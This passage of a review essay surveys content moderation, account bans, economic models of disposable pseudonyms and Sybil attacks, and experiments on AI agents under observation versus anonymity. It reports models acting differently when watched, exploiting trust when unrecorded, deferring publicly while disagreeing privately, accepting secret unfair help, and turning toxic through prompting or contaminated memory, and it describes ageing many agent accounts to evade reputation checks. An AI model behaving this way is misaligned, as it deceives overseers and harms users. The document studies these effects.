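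Reddit closed nearly 2,000 more communities in 2020, with weaker results. *The Great Ban* (2024) followed about 17,000 affected users over 14 months. About 16 per cent left Reddit, and those who stayed became 6.6 per cent less toxic on average, as scored by a classifier. But about 5 per cent of users became over 70 per cent more toxic than before. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that the users who became more toxic neither posted more nor received more approval from other users. Its explanation is that some people harass others for their own amusement. Such people don't need approval from other users, although they may still need someone to harass.

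Reddit's partial measure, the "quarantine", had no such effect on members. It puts a warning in front of a community and makes it harder to find. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) found that the number of new users fell by 79.5 per cent in r/TheRedPill and 58 per cent in r/The_Donald, but existing members used as much racist and misogynistic language as before.

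Deleting a single comment also stops others from reading it, but the effect on the author is hard to measure because they might have calmed down anyway. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* addresses this problem by studying members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community, who kept posting between breaking a rule and losing the comment. Removal reduced their rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but the study found no other improvement in their conduct.

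*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used 412 million comments on Facebook, where most people use their real names. It compared comments that scored just high enough for automatic deletion with ones that scored just below. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the commenter and, in threads of up to 20 comments, by other people as well. Removing an insult early seems to have kept some conversations from getting worse, which is consistent with the contagion studies of Call of Duty.

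### Wrongful bans and other costs

People can abuse the reporting system too. Dota 2 automatically mutes players after enough complaints, and Blackburn and Kwak note that players complained about being falsely reported. Call of Duty added a rule against malicious reporting in 2023. Automated detection avoids this problem but makes its own mistakes. A bug in Riot's new system for detecting disruptive speech in League of Legends caused it to punish harmless chat, and Riot reversed some of the penalties, according to GameRiv's *Riot Has Reversed The Chat Restriction Bans After Backlashes*.

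The accuracy of ToxMod, Modulate's moderation program, is harder to judge than the company's figures suggest. *Moderation challenges in digital gaming spaces*, a report by Take This and Modulate (Kowert and Woodwell), found that ToxMod flagged 26 per cent of 11,462 players in three smaller games at least once in 30 days, and 5 per cent for severe offences. The report puts the program's accuracy for severe offences above 99 per cent because game companies acted on nearly all of those flags. That shows how often moderators agreed with ToxMod, but not how much abuse it missed or whether punished players had a fair chance to object.

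The best-documented wrongful bans in 2026 happened at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March it said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts broke its rules and to handle appeals, and months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud, and a week after they appealed, it told them the decision was final. Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but Meta acted only after the newspaper intervened.

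More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. A wrongful ban does the most harm to people who have invested the most in their accounts, and the threat of a ban is most likely to restrain those same people.

Meta replied that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if these figures are right, a tool with a lower error rate can wrongly ban more people if it reviews far more accounts than the staff did. Each of those people needs an appeal that can correct the mistake.

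## Economic models of identities that are cheap to replace

A ban deters people only if they would lose something by coming back under another name. In economic models, misconduct is worthwhile when the gain from it exceeds the cost of a new account plus the value lost by starting again. Returning under a new name to escape a bad record is usually called whitewashing. Most models of whitewashing concern markets and file-sharing networks, where misconduct means cheating a partner, so they apply to abuse only to the extent that abusers weigh what they stand to lose.

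### A repeated game among strangers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a news report about people who faked illness in online support groups. An eating-disorder chat room drove out a woman who had invented her story, and she reappeared in a group for survivors of sexual abuse. When that group banished her, she joined another. A group for parents of premature babies also discovered an impostor. Many parents stopped posting, the group began checking that members were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

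Friedman and Resnick's model has a large population of players who meet over many periods. In each period, the players form random pairs, and each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each period, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the complete record of every name, but not who is using it.

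If nobody can change names, a mild punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 points in the next period, so cheating is a net loss as long as players seldom leave.

If names are free to replace, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning under a new one, since everybody cooperates with newcomers. A harsher rule still works in theory. If everyone stops cooperating for good once anyone cheats, a new name doesn't help the cheat, because nobody will cooperate with newcomers. But a single troublemaker, or one player who presses the wrong key by mistake, then ends cooperation for the whole population. Limiting the punishment to a fixed number of periods doesn't solve the problem, because in a large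 population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

### Why newcomers pay dues

One way to deter people from cheating and then changing names is to put newcomers at a disadvantage, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues." When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. Someone who cheats and changes names has to go through this again, which removes the profit from cheating.

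The dues have to be just frequent enough to cancel the 1-point gain from cheating. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave each period, so a cheat who returns under a new name has a 90 per cent chance of playing in the next period. In a meeting where dues apply, the cheat faces an established player nine times in ten and ends up 2 points worse off than a player who had not cheated. One time in ten the opponent is another newcomer, and the cheat loses only the chance to collect dues, which is worth 1 point. The average loss is 1.9 points, so established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of such meetings (0.9 × 1.9 × 0.58 is roughly 1). Players as a group then earn about 5 per cent less than they would with full cooperation.

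Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which newcomers pay dues to established players. Established players must do better than newcomers by some minimum amount, or somebody will cheat and start again under a new identity. Transferring value from newcomers to established players is the least wasteful way to create that gap, because it makes one group worse off and the other better off. Schemes in which newcomers begin with small stakes waste value instead of transferring it. Charging dues only after a period in which someone cheated would rarely spare newcomers, because somebody slips in almost every period.

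Dues take many forms outside the model. On eBay, sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods. Among traders of Magic playing cards, the person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other trader would send one back.

In *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, Gupta and Singh (2013) calculated how low a newcomer's starting reputation must be to deter whitewashing, in which members shed a bad reputation by rejoining under a new identity. They modeled a file-sharing network that serves members according to their reputation. With an average reputation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a member who shares files eventually does better than a serial whitewasher only if newcomers start at 0.036 or below. Newcomers would then get almost no service, which Gupta and Singh accept would discourage honest ones.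 They propose lowering the starting reputation when whitewashing seems common and raising it when it seems rare. Their estimate of whitewashing assumes that people who leave with a poor reputation have probably come back, so it also counts those who lost interest.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, someone can gain 50 points from one act of misconduct, after which the site closes the account. An established account earns its owner 10 points a period and a new one earns 2, so each period of dues reduces earnings by 8 points.

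If accounts are free, a returning offender loses 48 points over six periods of dues, so misconduct is still profitable. Over seven periods the loss is 56 points, which is enough to deter it. With a fee of 34 points for each new account, two periods are enough, because the fee and dues total 50 points and leave no profit.

| Fee for a new account | Periods of dues needed | What an offender pays to return | What each honest newcomer pays |
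|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 56 | 56 |
| 34 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The fee shortens the wait but hardly reduces the burden on honest newcomers. A site that can't tell them from returning offenders has to charge both the same amount, which must be at least as large as the gain from misconduct. The advantage of fees is that a site can distribute them among its members, whereas time spent as a newcomer is partly wasted.

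Fees also burden some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which some players are rich enough to care about money only a hundredth as much as the others. The fee would have to exceed 100 points to deter the rich players, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 points from their whole stay. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating would therefore keep the poor out. Requiring a phone number has a similar weakness, since some players can buy a second number much more easily than others.

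The example also assumes that a newcomer can't make the 50 points straight away. That is reasonable in a market, where people entrust little to strangers, but anyone can insult people from an account that is a minute old. Dues deter abuse only if new accounts also have less opportunity to commit it, for instance if they can't yet send messages to strangers.

### One pseudonym per person

To spare honest newcomers, a site would need to penalize offenders who return under new names without penalizing everyone else who joins. Friedman and Resnick propose a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given social arena, such as a game server or a set of support groups. People may still join under ordinary names, but others will distrust them, since they may be planning to drop those names later. In the model,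 everybody therefore chooses the permanent identifier, newcomers get full cooperation, and only those who slip up are punished.

In the worked example, honest newcomers would lose no points. A banned offender could not return and would lose 10 points in every remaining period, so the ban would deter anyone who expected to stay for at least five more periods. It would not deter someone who was about to leave. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players don't know when they will leave.

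The intermediary has to check who people are, but it doesn't have to learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with envelopes and carbon paper. A woman writes her new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has never had a pseudonym for this arena, signs the unopened envelope and returns it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can then show to other members as proof. In practice, encryption software replaces the envelope and carbon paper.

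Such a pseudonym hides the person, lasts, and can't be replaced. None of the real-name rules or account checks tried so far has offered all three. Unlike the South Korean checks, it leaves no stored link between nickname and person for hackers or the police to find. The intermediary could still guess who owns a pseudonym by watching which new one appears just after it signs an envelope, so Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random length of time before using theirs.

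The scheme has other weak points. People can lend or sell their real identities to someone who wants a second pseudonym. Somebody must also decide how wide an arena is. If one pseudonym covers the whole internet, a bad reputation follows its owner everywhere, but so do posts in an Alcoholics Anonymous group. The scheme also depends on an institution that can recognise every person exactly once. Friedman and Resnick expected both entry fees and permanent pseudonyms to "blossom" online, but large sites have mostly settled for email addresses and phone numbers.

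### Many identities at once

Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat whitewashing and Sybil attacks as separate threats to reputation systems, because a whitewasher uses one identity after another while a Sybil attacker uses many at once. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

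Douceur considered computers that know one another only through messages. Two of them can show they are separate only by doing something one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for a single puzzle. But a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pose as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, a participant can solve the puzzles one after another and pose as any number. If accepted members can vouch for others, then once enough fake members are accepted, they can vouch for an unlimited number of new ones.

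A trusted authority could eliminate the problem, but Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive in a large system. The permanent pseudonyms need the same check.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that a site cannot do without an authority by calculating reputations from members' ratings of one another if the scores are symmetric. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all accounts alike. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that lead to them, is a familiar example.

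Suppose that a member with a mediocre score creates enough fake accounts to copy the whole network, with the fakes rating one another exactly as the real members do. If the ranking is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, the fake version of the best-rated member must have the same score as the real one. The attacker then has a top-rated account without having earned it. In *Network Economics*, a university lecture, Loiseau (2016) adds that no symmetric ranking is safe even if an attacker can create only one extra account.

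Scores can resist Sybil attacks if they count only trust passed along a chain of ratings that starts from trusted accounts. Loiseau describes one such method that prevents fake accounts from raising their owner's score, and another that also prevents them from improving the owner's ranking. A newcomer whom no trusted member has rated starts with nothing, so this too is a form of dues. Somebody has to choose the trusted accounts, which brings back a kind of authority.

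### Ageing a thousand accounts side by side

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players hold one name at a time, so a player who cheats and then takes a new name has to spend a while as a newcomer. Human abusers are in roughly the same position, because few people could spend seven weeks posting politely under a thousand names. Someone who runs AI agents can easily do this with a program that registers the accounts and has each one post something harmless on a schedule. After seven weeks, all thousand accounts are established.

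In the worked example, suppose that keeping an agent's account active reduces the operator's payoff by 0.1 points a period. Ageing an account for seven periods then takes away 0.7 points, compared with a gain of 50. When the site bans one account, the operator switches to the next and never goes back to earning 2 points a period. Dues in the form of waiting time can't show that accounts belong to different people, because an operator can age many accounts at once and, unlike solving Douceur's puzzles, waiting uses up little that the operator has to ration.

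The design with a 34-point fee also fails, because the fee and two periods of ageing together cost 34.2 points, less than the gain. The fee would have to rise to nearly 50 points, and honest operators would have to pay it too.

This calculation assumes that the spare accounts have no other use. If an operator earned 10 points a period from each of the thousand, losing one would still reduce the operator's income until a replacement matured. Dues therefore somewhat deter a business that needs all its agents, but they do little to deter a spammer or harasser who needs only one trusted account at a time.

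In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) points out that rate limits work only if identities have a cost. A site that allows ten comments a day per account allows ten thousand a day to an operator with a thousand accounts. Prost proposes scoring authors on several measures and ranking them by their weakest one, so that inflating a single measure doesn't help. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation, but the ranking of honest authors also matched the quality of their work less closely.

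Gupta and Singh cite a proposal to recognise returning offenders by their habits, which tend to stay the same when they change names. That might work on people, but an AI agent's operator can also change the agent's habits by rewriting its persona file.

A site that wanted to apply the permanent pseudonym to agents would have to issue one to each operator. Limiting each agent to one identity would not help, because an operator can create another agent as easily as another account.

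### Reputation as discipline and temptation

Reputation can also encourage misconduct, because a trusted account has more to exploit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents sell services to people and to one another under accounts that their controllers can abandon. Customers entrust more business to an agent whose account has a better rating and a longer track record. In every period the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what customers have entrusted to it. If it takes it, the agent continues from a worse position, with either a damaged reputation or a new account.

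Whether reputation restrains the agent depends on how much it values future income. In the baseline figures of Gatta and colleagues, an honest agent earns 0.06 per unit of business, and a dishonest one can take 0.7. If income next period is worth 0.9 times as much as income today, a permanent stream of honest fees is worth 0.6 per unit, which is less than 0.7, so the temptation to cheat grows as the reputation improves. If income next period is worth 0.95 times as much, the stream is worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent less inclined to cheat. This comparison applies when reputations change slowly. When they change fast, the effect of a better reputation can depend on its current level.

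Gatta and colleagues also compared forcing an offender to restart with letting them keep the old account at a lower rating. Restarting generally left fewer situations in which cheating was advantageous, because an offender who keeps the account also keeps its long record and can recover faster. This supports closing accounts rather than lowering their ratings, but only where a long record is valuable and takes time to rebuild. Users who age spare accounts in advance undermine that condition.

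They then added a deposit, proportional to the business an agent handles, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. If a point next period is worth 0.9 of a point today and tying up money costs 3 per cent a period, then by their formula a deposit of about 14 per cent of the business handled is enough to stop the temptation to cheat from growing with reputation. In their calculations, larger deposits eventually removed every case in which cheating was profitable.

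Deposits are costly for honest operators, who can't use the money for anything else. Gatta and colleagues found that larger deposits also lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because each additional customer brings in less profit. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business, although it didn't make cheating profitable in any situation where it wasn't already.

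In the worked example, a deposit of 50 points would deter as well as a fee of 50. An honest newcomer would get the deposit back on leaving and would pay only for having it tied up, which at 3 per cent comes to 1.5 points a period. That is 15 points over ten periods, but anyone who stayed for more than 33 would pay more than the fee. An operator with a thousand accounts would have to tie up 50,000 points, so the burden grows with each account, unlike the burden of waiting. But somebody has to decide when an owner forfeits the deposit, and a mistaken ban would take the owner's deposit as well as the account. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits partly because fees don't require such decisions.

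Gatta and colleagues leave out operators whose accounts rate one another, which has already happened in an agent registry. The misconduct they model is also closer to theft than to harassment, because the offender takes a customer's money. The temptation they describe may still apply to harassment, since a trusted account gives a harasser a larger audience and makes false accusations more believable.

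### Calculating and impulsive abusers

All of these models assume an actor who compares gains with losses, but much abuse doesn't fit this description. Occasional offenders commit most of the abuse in League of Legends, and they are unlikely to be comparing a gain of 50 with a loss of 56 when they lose their temper mid-match. Having a long-held account did not seem to restrain players in World of Tanks either. Higher dues would make it harder to return after a ban, but they would not prevent the outburst that led to it.

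The models make some allowance for people who don't calculate. Gupta and Singh give each member a level of honesty, and a member returns under a new name only if the starting reputation is high enough to overcome it. Friedman and Resnick include a few malicious players who enjoy seeing others suffer. Dues stop everyone else from being drawn into cheating, but the malicious players remain a constant source of trouble, much like people who hit the wrong key by mistake.

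Friedman and Resnick also assume that everyone can see an accurate record of past conduct. They acknowledge that eBay's users hesitated to leave negative feedback for fear of getting it in return. In games, many offences go unrecorded because players don't report them, and an offender with a clean record has no reason to change names.

How well these economic models fit AI agents depends on the operator. Someone who ages a thousand accounts to harass a target is planning ahead, and matches the calculating actor in the models better than most human abusers do. An operator who leaves an agent running for days without reading its posts doesn't match it at all, because no person is weighing the risk to the account when the agent writes an insult. Experiments would be needed to show whether the language model takes that risk into account by itself.

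## Controlled experiments on AI agents

The experiments closest to that question tell a language model whether others will see what it does and compare its choices in the two cases, rather than threatening it with a ban. Something like disinhibition would make models behave worse when nobody could see them. Many models in these experiments do become less cooperative or less agreeable, but the effect varies greatly between models, and the choices mostly concern sharing money or casting a vote.

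### Contributions to a shared pot

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a public goods game. Each agent began with 10 tokens and decided in every round what share of its wealth to put into a common pot. The researchers tripled the pot and divided it equally among all ten, so each token returned only 0.3 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent did best by giving nothing, although the group did best if everyone gave everything.

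Each agent saw what every other agent had given in the public condition, but only the group's average in the anonymous condition. Some groups also included one or two "anchoring agents", simple programs that always gave everything they had. Three runs of every combination with each of three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) made 108 sessions of ten rounds each.

Without anchoring agents, contributions typically started at around 55 per cent of an agent's wealth and then fell by about three percentage points (0.031) a round. Showing individual contributions raised that trend by 0.031, which cancelled the decline. One anchoring agent had almost the same effect (+0.029), and two turned the decline into a rise. The baseline decline is for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini's trend was 0.044 higher, so by these estimates its contributions would have grown slightly even in an anonymous group.

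It isn't clear that the agents were responding to being seen, because the public condition also gave them more information. They could tell who was giving and could pick out the program that always gave everything. A cleaner test would give each agent the same information about the others in both conditions and change only whether the others could see its contribution.

After the tenth round, the researchers told each agent that it would play a single round with nine strangers, and let it keep only a summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with anchoring agents gave no more to the strangers than agents from groups without them, so the effect of the anchoring agents' good example had not lasted. How much an agent gave depended most on its model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of its 10 tokens, Gemini stayed generous, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

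GPT-4.1 was also the model that changed most when others could watch it. Hu and colleagues asked agents to predict what the rest of the group would give, and GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it predicted. When contributions were public and the group contained two anchoring agents, it gave more. Hu and colleagues call this a "Chameleon Effect" and suspect that training on human approval taught the model to look good under scrutiny. The paper is inconsistent about whether the change lasted. In the discussion, they write that GPT-4.1 returned to self-interest as soon as the scrutiny ended, but their results show that agents from this one condition gave about two tokens more to the strangers. That estimate comes from six sessions at most, so it is weak evidence either way.

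### Named and secret ballots

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told a model that it and 19 other people in a meeting would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave the model a private preference, such as the apple, and told it that the colleagues it had asked all preferred the banana. To vary anonymity, they changed one sentence of the prompt, which said either that the ballot was named and everyone would see the vote, or that it was secret. Neither fruit is the right answer, so a model that switches is not simply learning from better-informed colleagues.

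Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often in the named ballot: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, which followed them every time. The smaller Llama model ignored its colleagues in every condition. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot alone, but followed its colleagues more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that it would keep working with the same people.

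This result looks like the reverse of what SIDE predicts, which is that people in a group follow its norms more closely when they are anonymous to one another. It does not test SIDE, however, because the prompt mentions only a meeting and some colleagues and gives the model no group to identify with. The model's position resembles that of the people in the 1955 conformity experiment who judged alone, and they too followed others more when identifiable. Bito and colleagues modelled their ballot on that experiment but left out the part in which people formed a group first. To test SIDE, researchers would have to give agents a shared identity and a known norm, then hide everything that distinguishes one member from another.

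*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Across 18 models, it found that agents treated strangers according to group labels and observed norms, and individuals they knew according to reputation. SIDE would predict something similar, with the group mattering most when its members are interchangeable. The finding may not hold for the newest models. In one of the main setups, two current Claude models showed no bias towards a label, and modern OpenAI models scored too near the top of the scale for the test to distinguish between them. Fifteen of the 18 models also came from a single provider.

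Bito and colleagues also tested how a lasting name affects an agent's influence. They added a history of earlier meetings in which others had agreed with proposals from a speaker called agent_57 and the group had adopted them. Four of the six models then followed agent_57 more than a speaker without that record. Three of them also followed a stranger more if the stranger wore the same colour of shirt as agent_57. A pseudonym can therefore gain influence among agents as it does among people, and some of that influence may pass to accounts that resemble it.

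### Disagreement in public and off the record

Tests on newer models suggest that privacy matters most when speaking openly has negative consequences. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, a political bill or the submission of a research paper. At each turn, an agent first gave its position in a reply it was told would stay confidential, then gave its position to the other agent.

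With no further context, an agent's public and off-the-record positions differed in about 3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to roughly 40 per cent when the researchers gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a grant application that depended on their relationship. The dependent agent often moved towards the other's position in public, and off the record it sometimes gave career risk or an obligation to a sponsor as the reason. Under this pressure, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its position in 9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 60 to 67 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in over 90 per cent.

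This is the closest these experiments come to disinhibition, because the models expressed disagreement in private that they held back in public. But disagreeing only in private isn't abusive. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also warn against treating the confidential reply as the model's real opinion. The model wrote each reply for a particular audience.

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, collected about 71,000 pairs of posts and critical replies from Reddit and Moltbook, and asked models to respond to the criticism. A model could engage with it, acknowledge it briefly or decline to respond. The prompt described the criticism as either visible to other commenters or hidden from them.

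| Model | Declined when the criticism was visible | Declined when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, run in the Claude Code program | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, called directly | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Codex | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B (open) | 23.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (open) | 23.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B (open) | 6.2% | 7.1% |
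| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the proprietary models withdrew more often when other people could see the criticism, which Zhang, Chu and Krishnan describe as the opposite of what people do. Two of the four open models, whose weights anyone can download, withdrew more often when the criticism was hidden, and the other two responded almost the same way in both cases. The open models were far smaller, so size could explain the difference as well as openness. The effect also depended on the software around the model. Visibility raised Opus 4.7's refusals by 31 points inside Claude Code but by only 5 when the researchers called the model directly.

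In two other experiments, observation affected recent models, but the results don't suggest a simple rule. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a leading agent visible to its workers spoke about 195 more words than they did, while a hidden one spoke about 162 fewer and devoted more of its output to private deliberation. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, unfair help in a game. Opus 5's willingness to accept it varied with the kind of help and the wording about who was watching.

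### Hiding who gave which answer

If agents defer to colleagues who can identify them, hiding names might improve their decisions. Researchers have tested this in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The prompt normally marks each earlier answer as the agent's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed those marks in *When Identity Skews Debate*.

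They treat an agent as holding a score for each possible answer. After a round in which it disagreed with a peer, the agent adds a weight to its own previous answer and another weight to the peer's. Its chance of choosing an answer next time is that answer's score divided by the total of all scores. The agent's tendency to switch, minus its tendency to stay, is therefore:

(score of the peer's answer − score of its own answer + weight for the peer − weight for itself) ÷ total score

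The two scores represent what the agent believed before it read the latest answers. The two weights depend on whether an answer is the agent's own or a peer's, so an agent that can't tell them apart has to weight both equally. If some deference disappears when the marks showing whose answer is whose are removed, that deference must have come from the weights.

When marks showed which answer was its own, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters switched to its peer's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements on medical exam questions and kept its own in 19 per cent. Without the marks, it switched in 51 per cent and kept its own in 49 per cent. It also abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 64 per cent less often, but corrected its own wrong answers 15 per cent less often. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the marks made agents more deferential in 18 of 20 cases. Hiding identity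 made agents more independent here, which is consistent with the secret ballot results. But these agents had no lasting names or reputations, and the experiment hid only which answer was their own.

Hiding names has more complicated effects in a larger system. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, studied a program in which three models score political statements and may revise their scores after seeing the others'. Hiding the models' names only at the revision stage changed almost nothing. When Dietrich also hid the name of the model that checked the facts, copies of a single model deferred to one another less, and models in a mixed group deferred more. The results varied a lot between runs, so the finding for the mixed group in particular needs repeating. An agent that recognises its peers as copies of itself may have a reason to trust them other than their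 reputation.

### Repeated games without identities

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had AI models play the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in Friedman and Resnick's model, where cheating is called defecting. In single-round games, the prompt stated either that the model's choice would go on a public record that future opponents could see, or that it was anonymous. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when told their choice was public, compared with 3.9 points for models trained mainly to follow instructions.

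A lasting record changed how others treated an agent far more than it changed the agent's own conduct. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with opponents who had a good public score than with those who had a bad one, and instruction-following models 37 points more often. In private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with the highest possible score than against those just below it, which fits the idea that agents exploit trust when their actions aren't recorded.

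In another experiment, five agents played ten-round matches against one another over several episodes and never learned whom they were facing. They saw the moves in the current match and the total numbers of cooperative and uncooperative moves in earlier episodes. This resembles a forum where everyone registers a new account for every conversation, so no one builds a reputation, good or bad.

The researchers then instructed two of the five agents to stay cooperative and resist retaliating. With reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated more than they did in groups without such members, but with instruction-following models they cooperated less. A cooperative minority can apparently raise cooperation among anonymous agents, though only with some models. Jung and colleagues did not run the same matches with names, so the results don't establish how much anonymity reduced cooperation.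 Agents could also still punish a defector later in the same match. All five models were small and open, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

### Exposure to abuse

Free-riding and defection are selfish but not abusive, and none of these experiments gave agents an occasion to insult anyone. In other experiments that did, most models seldom wrote abuse unless the prompt pushed them towards it.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts as the person it was imitating. They counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.6 out of 1 on Perspective, a classifier for comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. About 5 per cent of the real users' replies were toxic by this measure.

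The models produced few toxic replies when the prompt gave only the user's political leaning. Toxicity rose when the prompt instead contained the user's name, profile and 30 of their posts, without stating the leaning, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Nearly all the models also tended to be more toxic than the person they were copying, with more than half of their replies more toxic than the typical post in the prompt. An operator who fills a persona file with their own angry posts may therefore get an agent that is ruder than they are.

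Direct instructions also work. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) used carefully worded instructions, without retraining, to make models trained to be safe behave toxically throughout a simulated discussion. The agents also rarely chose to stay silent. An agent that always replies keeps an argument going after a person might have tired of it and left.

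An agent can also pick up hostility from other agents. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 pairs of simulated forum conversations. The two conversations in a pair were identical except that the first agent to reply was told to be hostile in one and constructive in the other. The agents that followed had neutral instructions. Detoxify, an open-source classifier of toxic language, scored every message from 0 to 1, and the averages excluded the first replier's messages.

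| What the later agents could read | Rise in average score, all later messages | Rise for messages written after a summary that passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.268 | No summary |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | No summary |
| That message and a running summary | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| The summary alone | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Message and summary, after rewriting toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
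| Message and summary, after redacting toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

In the tests with GPT-4o mini, every summary scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxic text, because they described a heated argument without repeating the insults. A filter that checked only the summaries would have passed all of them, yet the agents that read them wrote more hostile replies. Removing hostile messages before the agent summarised them worked much better than cleaning the summary afterwards.

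The size of the hidden effect depends on the measure and the model. With the summary alone, the average over all later messages barely rose. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rise after clean-looking summaries was only 0.015, about a tenth of the rise with GPT-4o mini. The classifier may also give a high score to a reply that quotes an insult to object to it. The result still matters for agents like those on OpenClaw, which carry a memory file from one session to the next, because a quarrel could affect an agent's tone with people who had no part in it.

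Abuse can also make a group of agents less effective. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found that debates between agents took longer to reach a conclusion as participants became more toxic. For a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, mild toxicity lengthened debates by about 22 per cent. The smaller models were more sensitive to toxicity, but the study compared only three models, each from a different developer, so size may not be the reason.

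### Thin anonymity, famous games and operators' instructions

In most of these experiments, the prompt told the model that it was anonymous. A model told that its ballot is secret loses nothing if the ballot is not secret, and it has no account worth protecting. The games without identities removed lasting records, but no experiment let an agent abandon a name with a bad reputation and choose a new one. The effect of disposable identities has therefore not been tested in the laboratory on either agents or people, though testing it on agents would be much cheaper.

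The models may also have learned in training what result an experiment is expected to produce. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's famous experiment, in which people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them did. When the prompt described it as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the majority in 83 per cent of trials, often after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. With invented symbols in place of lines, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell to 39 per cent, so part of the effect probably depended on using the textbook version of the task.

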